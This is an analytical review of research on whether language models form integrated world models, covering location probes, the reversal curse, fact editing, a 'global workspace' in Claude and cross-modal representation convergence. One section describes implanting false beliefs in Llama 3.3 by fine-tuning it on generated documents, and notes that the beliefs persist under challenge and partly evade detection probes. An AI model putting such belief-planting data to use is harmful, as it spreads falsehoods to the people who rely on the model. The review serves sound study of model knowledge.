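A good fit does not prove that the model itself arranged the places on a map. Suppose its activations record only which country each place is in. A linear probe could then compute

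predicted latitude = Σ (latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

The probe would learn each country's latitude from its own training data, so its predictions would look like a map even though the model had only a list of countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves. To test it, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For places in the left-out countries, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence that the model has its own map.

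Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of the experiment with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed once for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. The average of the vectors for the words in a place name predicted locations with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same places. Knowing only the correct country gives 0.96, so even a high score is little evidence of geographic knowledge within countries. Within countries, the latitudes that the probe read from Llama 2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the probes for every representation did worse than a constant guess at the continent's average location.

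Llama 2 encodes more about a place's location than which country it is in. Half of the locations predicted from its activations were within about 760 km of the true place, compared with about 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a place's country could predict linearly. A new probe still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The static vectors accounted for only part of this. The model seems to have many rough regional maps, but the evidence for one coordinate system covering the whole world is weak.

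Simple word statistics can produce such maps because texts mention nearby places together more often than distant ones. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically how this pattern gives word vectors a map-like layout, and reports similar layouts in language models. The result still counts as a map, since surveyors also draw maps from distances between pairs of places. Whether the model uses the map matters more. Gurnee and Tegmark provide some evidence that a model uses its representation of dates. When they fixed the activity of a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out. A stronger test of integration would move a city on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about the city's climate and neighbours also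 changed.

### Identifying a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could combine facts from separate training examples. They gave five famous cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short questions and answers per city. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another city, but never the coded city's real name.

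Three distances are enough to locate a city. If φ and λ are its latitude and longitude, and φᵢ and λᵢ are those of a known city, the distance d between them satisfies

cos(d/R) = sin φ sin φᵢ + cos φ cos φᵢ cos(λ − λᵢ)

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Each distance therefore puts the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one. Suppose City 50337 is 3,200 km from Cairo and 7,900 km from Harare. The two circles cross at two points, one in northern France and the other in Kazakhstan. Cairo and Harare both lie at about 31° east, so the two points are mirror images across that line of longitude. A third distance, from Montreal, settles the matter.

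| Known city | Distance to Paris | Distance to the point in Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 3,200 km | 3,200 km |
| Harare | 7,900 km | 7,900 km |
| Montreal | 5,500 km | 8,600 km |

The task was harder than this because the researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance. With errors of that size, Brussels would also fit all three distances. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so no single example revealed the location. But each coded city came with distances to 500 others. If the errors were independent, an ideal solver could combine the distances to locate the city to within roughly 10 km.

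After this training, GPT-3.5 gave the correct name of the coded city 56% of the time. It was also asked to choose a common local food from five options, where the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries. It gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The model did this without writing out any reasoning, and no training example mentioned food. GPT-4 did better.

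The easiest way for the network to learn the distances may have been to treat "City 50337" as another name for Paris. It already had information about where Paris is, so this one link would reduce its errors on hundreds of examples, and would also connect City 50337 to what it had learned about French food. If so, the experiment shows that the model's knowledge of distances, countries and food is connected through the city, which counts as integration.

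This explanation also fits the failures. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. An ideal Bayesian reader would also start by favouring famous cities, but enough distances would outweigh that preference. Because of these failures, the researchers chose famous cities for the main experiment, so its success rates would probably not hold for places in general. They also told the model that each code stood for a real city.

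The model had trouble with distances too. Its typical error was 283 km for cities at least 2,000 km away, but it did worse on closer ones, which were outside the range of its training data. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline.

Other tasks in the study did not involve famous names. In one, the researchers trained models on single tosses of biased coins, then tried to tell from each model's answers whether it had trained on a coin with a bias of 0.7 or 0.8. Distinguishing the two biases with 90% reliability takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly, although every model rated 0.8 as more likely. In another task, GPT-3.5 learned simple functions from pairs of numbers and could often state the rule, such as "add 14". But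 when applying one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. The model could gather many observations into one fact more easily than it could combine two facts.

Narrow training can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on obsolete bird names. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona, but the effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B. This resembles the Bayesian narrowing of possible worlds, with the old bird names as evidence for the 19th century. But the model may only have inferred what kind of writer to imitate, so a consistent persona does not show that its knowledge of the world is equally consistent.

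### Facts that work in only one direction

Anyone who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can answer both who composed it and what Hawthorne composed. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often cannot. They invented facts like this one, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each, always with the name and the description in the same order, and then asked questions in both directions.

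| Order in the training sentences | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training text put the name before the description, a model given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more data did not help, nor did adding other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences are reversible. But models could easily reverse the original sentence when it was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic.

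The pattern was similar for real facts. In one test, GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of the celebrities, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4's training may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals, but earlier models without such training had the same difficulty.

The training objective helps explain the failure. A sentence that ends with Hawthorne's name trains the network to predict the name from the description, but not the description from the name. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reward both predictions. These methods improved the reversed answers, but the networks seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact. If so, a model can answer both questions correctly without having integrated the fact, and its two records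 could later disagree.

The reversal curse may not affect every kind of network. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute it to a failure to bind concepts together. They overcame it with a network that predicts representations instead of tokens, and they did not need specially arranged training data.

### Editing a fact and following its consequences

Researchers can also change a fact directly by adjusting selected numbers inside a trained network. Such an edit should have *ripple effects*, or changes in other facts that depend on the edited one. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, who is married to Mary. The model then gives Carol as Alice's father but still gives Rose, not Mary, as her mother.

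*SUIT* (2025) reports how well a model's related answers change after researchers make 100 separate edits with AlphaEdit, a leading editing method. The model always answered correctly when a question used another name for the edited fact's subject, but only 21% of its answers about the fact's logical consequences were correct. It scored 48% and 0% on two tests of combining the edited fact with others.

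Some of these failures are less serious than they look. Alice's parents may not be married to each other, so keeping Rose as her mother is not a contradiction. The edit also bypasses the model's normal way of learning by changing only one association, whereas a person who learned of a new father would probably also hear something about the circumstances. Poor ripple effects therefore show that the model does not automatically revise its stored facts, though it might do so if given fuller evidence.

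Recent methods get better results partly by supplying the consequences of an edit. *ChainEdit* applies a rule about families, queries the model for Carol's spouse, and then also edits Alice's mother. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) pairs a change of American president with a change of first lady, and lists facts that should stay the same, such as the capital. The need to supply these consequences in 2026 suggests that a direct edit still does not reliably change related facts by itself.

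In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model much richer evidence for false claims. For each claim, they had another model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried AlphaEdit and persuasive prompts.

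One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained on the documents generally applied the false claims in such tasks, as did models given persuasive prompts, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Some of this success may be due to documents that stated the consequences directly, because the descriptions used to generate the documents included possible implications. The cost estimates are better evidence because they required several further steps.

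Prompting and training produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. Models given persuasive prompts often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. Models trained on the documents usually kept it, even after a warning that their training had included something false. In a later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept claims given in the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the claims after repeated objections.

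Slocum and colleagues also used probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. For most kinds of claim, these probes classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter probe, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. It may have responded to the unusual style of the generated documents rather than to disbelief in the claims.

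The claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. This is partly what we would expect of an integrated model, because such claims conflict with many of its other beliefs. But the resistance was inconsistent. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used this law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When asked to criticise a text that stated the law, however, the model correctly identified it as false, so the new law had not replaced the old one.

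### Which failures remain in 2026

The reversal curse has weakened but not disappeared. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the passage up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning, these two models could not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

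Reasoning before answering reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. The models also had no particular difficulty with reversed questions in multiple-choice form, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that the models have learned the connection in both directions. A simpler explanation is that the options let a model recall the fact in the usual direction. A model asked which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, can start from Oasis and recall the club. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model propose bands and check each one.

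Combining facts from memory remains difficult even for very large models. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on questions that require a chain of facts, without letting them write out the steps. A two-step example would be naming the capital of the country where a certain person was born. The models had learned every fact involved, but correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps.

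Scale alone has improved this ability slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that were trained from scratch and then asked for the birth year of a person they had to identify through someone else. Most scored close to random guessing. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

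Models that write out their reasoning can avoid much of this problem. Each fact they recall becomes part of the text they continue from, so they can connect facts that their training left separate. But they have to do this again for each question, and a model that answers immediately may miss a consequence of facts it has learned.

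## One internal format for many kinds of concept

A model that answers a two-step question without writing out the intermediate step has to keep the first step's result in a form that the second step can use. If the form differed for every subject, language and type of question, the model would need a separate connection for each combination. With a common form, any later step could use any earlier result, and one part of a world model could more easily constrain another.

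*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a shared internal format in Anthropic's Claude models. The paper calls it a *workspace*, a term from a theory of the human brain in which many specialised systems share information through one small channel.

### Reading words from an activation

The researchers' method, the *Jacobian lens*, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. If one number in an activation at layer ℓ rises slightly, the numbers in the last layer change too, both for the same token and for later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all these rates of change, and the lens uses its average:

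J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation for token t′, which is either t itself or a later token. The average covers such pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of text. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The product J_ℓ h_ℓ estimates what the activation contributes to the last layer, and norm rescales that estimate. W_U is the model's own table for converting its last activation into a score for every token. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

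The averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on the text. An activation that represents a spider might make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a fairy tale. Over many texts, such effects largely cancel out, leaving the tendency to produce "spider".

The lens gives every token its own direction in the activations, called a *lens vector*. Only about 25 lens vectors are clearly active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. This small part is the proposed workspace. The readouts make little sense in the first third of the layers and predict the next token in the last few, so the workspace seems to lie in the layers between.

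Unlike a probe, the lens does not require researchers to choose a property in advance and label examples of it. It also measures an effect on the output rather than a correlation. But it only approximates that effect, because it treats everything the later layers do as one fixed calculation.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the readout, and the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations:

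c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two lens vectors. Multiplying the activation h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives c, the amount of each vector in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the activation contained 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", it would contain 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby" after the swap, with the rest unchanged. After this change, the model answered "Rugby".

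This outcome is partly built into the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so the researchers also measured concepts without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model responded to a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a workspace part, made of up to 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The workspace part typically held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it alone put the target among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, with an equally large edit, did so in 5%.

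The researchers also tested whether the model uses the workspace to reason, beyond just naming concepts. They used questions such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout from the middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the answer changed to match the substituted concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

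Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the animal swap changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also compared the workspace part with the remainder on 90 two-step questions, using a separate measure of each intermediate concept.

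| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The two lens vectors | 60% |
| Workspace part of the concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the workspace held fixed | 6% |

The remainder held most of the variance and did have some effect, but mainly by changing what later appeared in the workspace.

The steps of longer calculations were also visible. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The readout also showed plans. Given a first line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with a line ending in "coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

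The unedited model answered nearly all of the two-step questions correctly, so these questions were much easier than the chains of facts that recent models often fail to connect. The swaps show how a model combines facts when it succeeds, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

### One concept in several operations

Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap inside the model, from "France" to "China", for questions about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to the correct ones for China. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds a question about currency, which the model answered with "Yuan". These results suggest that the model uses a shared representation of the country, because changing a separate copy for one kind of question should affect only that kind of answer.

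This is a form of abstraction. The model seems to have an operation such as "capital of" that works on whichever country the workspace contains. It can combine such operations with many different contents without a separate rule for each pair.

The full test was less successful than this example. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations for each, and the swap produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, so the model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or in a form that the lens cannot read. The experiment is evidence that the model can reuse a concept. But because all the concepts and operations were familiar, it does not test whether the model can extract a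 new general law, unlike the orbit experiments.

### What happens outside the workspace

A model with a single, fully integrated record of a text's language should use that record for every task. The researchers tested this with passages in languages such as Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the part of the prompt that contained the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
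|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The model also still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish passage. The swap did not change the passage itself, so the model could continue in Spanish by using the text directly. Even so, one part of the network used the altered record while another did not, and nothing reconciled the two, which is evidence against full integration.

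Some information enters the workspace only when a task requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke lines.

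In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on multiple-choice questions and on finding an answer in a text barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, which let it keep intermediate results in the text.

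### Languages, code, proteins and pictures

A common format should also work across different kinds of input. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger", along with "Chinese". Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". The model had apparently found the opposite in a form common to both languages, then expressed it in Chinese.

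This form is not necessarily English. The lens can only output tokens, and a language-neutral concept might appear as an English word simply because English is common in the text used to build the lens.

Earlier research had suggested the same. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues found that Llama 2 models passed through representations close to English words when processing other languages. The same year, Anthropic researchers described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they had used only text to find the feature. But Claude 3 Sonnet had learned from images during training, so the result did not show that training on text alone would produce a representation that also responds to images.

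The Jacobian lens also gives meaningful readouts for inputs other than ordinary prose. When Claude read code with an unmentioned bug, "ERROR" appeared in the readout. When it read the amino-acid letters of a fluorescent protein, the readout gave the protein's biological function. Another readout showed that the model had recognized a face in a picture made of keyboard characters. In each case the model had derived a concept that describes the symbols and represented it in the same format as concepts from prose.

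These examples are weaker evidence than the swaps, because they show only that the concepts were present. They also all reached the model as text tokens. Even the face was drawn in text characters, so it tests whether the model can recognise a shape in text but not whether it can use photographs. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the workspace depends on words because words are the model's only way to act. They expect that, if this is right, a model that can also generate images may develop a visual part of its workspace.

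### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory behind the comparison. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available for speech, reasoning and other functions. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the new research a landmark, partly because the workspace developed through training without anyone building it in. They suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for any system that must chain reasoning steps and reuse their results.

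Gurnee and colleagues also describe several differences from the human workspace. In people, a faint stimulus tends either to enter the workspace suddenly or to fade away, and the first version of the research had not shown anything similar. The researchers then blended the input for two countries in sentences such as one about where somebody's sister wanted to travel. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations were usually close to one country or the other.

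Many of the 25 active lens vectors describe the same idea, so their number doesn't imply a much larger capacity than human working memory, which Dehaene and Naccache put at three or four items. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the readout after the first few words, including words it had not yet reached, because the readout had captured the category rather than the individual items.

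If beliefs can affect one another only when they are in the workspace together, its small capacity limits how much of a world model can become consistent at once. A model could still combine more beliefs by using the workspace repeatedly as it writes.

Claude also lacks the brain's continuous internal feedback and can extend its processing only by producing more tokens. Dehaene and Naccache add that it has no body and no lasting memory of events, since a conversation does not change the connections in its network.

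*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a more sceptical assessment by Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious. In the classic theory, the workspace coordinates separate specialised modules, but Gurnee and colleagues did not find such modules in Claude. Butlin and his co-authors suggest the network may instead consist of many circuits that differ widely in how sophisticated and interconnected they are. Some representations could then have broad influence without integrating the whole system.

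The broad influence has good support. In the middle layers, the processing step after attention amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings in an open-weight model, so those findings are not limited to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

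The most serious acknowledged limit for the question of world models is that the lens reads concepts without the relations between them. A readout with "dog", "bite" and "man" would not show who bit whom. A world model needs such relations. The language model may represent them in a way that the lens misses, but this method cannot yet show that the workspace contains them.

The lens also works only for concepts with a single-token name. For "photosynthesis", it found only the fragment "phot". An extension handles longer words by averaging activations from passages in which the word is about to appear. When the researchers used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from Russian to German. Some readouts still make no sense, the lens may be missing content in the early layers, and the researchers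 cannot predict which tasks will depend on the workspace.

### Representing a structure without using it

The concepts in these experiments were familiar from training, but a model also has to handle structures that first appear in a prompt, such as the layout of an unfamiliar building. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied this with common words placed on hidden grids and rings, the kind of puzzle that Matsutani and colleagues later set with names of fruits. As the sequence of neighbouring words in the prompt grew longer, the activations for the words gradually took on the shape of the hidden structure, even though it was unrelated to the words' ordinary meanings.

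Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can do anything with such a structure. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on grids of 16 or 25 words and on lines of the same lengths. One of their measures was

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E falls as the activations for neighbouring words move closer together relative to those for other pairs.

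The models reliably continued a sequence with a valid neighbour when they did so immediately. Their performance dropped sharply when the sequence was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the model's reply. The activations for the words in the sequence matched the hidden structure about equally well in both cases, so the models had learned the layout but struggled to use it even a few tokens later.

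A harder task gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and asked them to apply it to another word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the smaller grid for moves of one or two places. For moves of one place, this is only slightly better than choosing any neighbour seen in the sequence, which would be right 33% of the time. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The activations for the words also matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the original sequence, so the layout apparently did not carry over to the part of the prompt where the task required it.

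Written reasoning helped only partly. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both. Some models did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, and they often recognised that a sequence came from a grid. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

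Matsutani and colleagues showed in September 2026 that models can learn to use such a map from solved examples in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues had already tried this with little success, but they used at most three examples, all with the same arrangement of words. Matsutani and colleagues used up to 32, each with a different arrangement. Accuracy improved even when the examples came from grids of another shape, so the models were not just copying the layout.

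The examples shifted the whole map within the activations, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the ones that had encoded it before, but the words kept roughly the same positions relative to one another. A probe trained on activations from prompts with solved examples could not read the map when the examples were absent. With the examples, the models also directed more of their attention to the original sequence and less to the instructions. The examples may have moved the map into a form that later layers could use, much as a question about line length brings a character count into Claude's workspace. Matsutani and colleagues did not use the Jacobian lens, so it is unknown whether the two effects have the same cause.

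Better use of the map explains only part of the improvement. Solved examples can also teach shortcuts, such as ruling out words that cannot be the answer. The same kind of prompt improved performance on web tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. But the models solved so few whole puzzles that the researchers scored individual squares, and on ARC-AGI-1 copying the input grid gets 51% of squares right. The maps were also static, so these experiments did not test whether a model can learn from a prompt how a new world changes.

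## Whether image models and text models arrive at the same representation

Claude's workspace holds concepts from prose, code and protein sequences in one format, but Claude is a single network. A harder test compares networks trained separately on different kinds of data. If a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text arrange their representations of the same things in the same way, a natural explanation is that both arrangements come from the world that the photographs show and the text describes.

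In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They therefore predict that image models and text models will arrive at the same representation. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better networks come closer to representing the objects that cast them.

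"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect image models and text models to arrive at the same representation. Each task a network must perform rules out some possible representations, so few remain for a network that performs thousands of tasks well. Larger networks can also get closer to the best available representation, whatever design they start from. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which makes it less likely that two large networks will settle on different complicated ones.

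To describe what the networks might be converging on, Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised world. Some training methods teach a network to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the best solution, the similarity between the activations for two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose plates and forks each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%. By chance they would coincide in only 1%, so their similarity is log 5. If every event produced exactly one image and exactly one description, the words would coincide exactly as often as the objects do in photographs. Networks trained on either would then learn the same similarities.

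Evidence from colours gives some support to this argument. A layout of colours computed from how often they occur near each other in photographs roughly matched the layout in language models, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

Real images and texts do not correspond one to one. The caption "A dog on a beach" fits countless photographs, and each photograph could have many captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no description conveys the whole experience of a solar eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. They expect the two kinds of network to agree only on information that images and text share. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that modalities share structure but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It notes that the one-to-one assumption already makes the co-occurrence statistics identical in every modality.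 The argument therefore describes what perfect agreement would look like, and measurements are needed to find out how close real networks come to it.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers cannot compare the activations of two networks number by number, because the lists differ in length and the same position can stand for different things. They compare which items each network places close together instead. The image network processes n pictures and the text network processes their n captions. For each item i, researchers find its k nearest neighbours in each network and count how many are the same. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is

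s = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Suppose k is 3 and a picture of a sailing boat has the neighbours {A, B, C}, while its caption has {B, C, D}. The two sets share B and C, so this item scores 2/3. A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both networks, and unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1).

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The score reached only 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of 10 neighbours were the same, compared with 0.1 of 10 expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

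Agreement also varies widely between pictures, which the average does not show. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, ranked the same 1,024 pictures by how closely four vision models agreed about them. On a related neighbour-based measure, vision and text models matched up to twice as well on the pictures with the most agreement among vision models as on the others. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but considers network capacity unlikely to fully explain the agreement, because a representation also depends on the input data.

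### Removing similarity that arises by chance

Some similarity scores rise as networks get larger, even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. They affect global measures most, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the similarities between items i and j in the two networks, after centring. CKA works much like a correlation and uses every pair of items, including distant ones.

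One cause is width, the number of values in each activation. Even two sets of random activations have a positive CKA, which grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. In these comparisons, that ratio was as high as 8. Width barely affects the neighbour score, because the score's chance level depends only on k and n.

The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

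Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the data:

1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same order in every layer, and repeat the whole computation.
3. Do this many times, for example 200, to find out what scores arise without the correct pairing.
4. Find the threshold c that about 5% of these scores exceed.
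5. Replace the original score s with max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0).

If the original score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Any original score up to 0.25 becomes zero, and a perfect score stays at 1.

The researchers applied this procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

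### Fifteen million items instead of a thousand

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether those neighbourhoods are really local. A set of 1,024 varied pictures might contain only a few cars, which would be another car's nearest neighbours in both networks because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in the image network might be a different car photographed from the same angle, while in the text network it might be a caption that names the same model of car, whatever the angle. Both matches are reasonable, but they are no longer the same. A denser set is therefore a stricter test, because the two networks must also give the most weight to the same details.

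The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections.

| Items to choose from | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

At k = 10, the average number of shared neighbours fell from 1.35 to 0.08. This is still far above chance, which would give a score below one in a million. But pairs of networks trained on the same modality scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a large collection does not by itself eliminate agreement.

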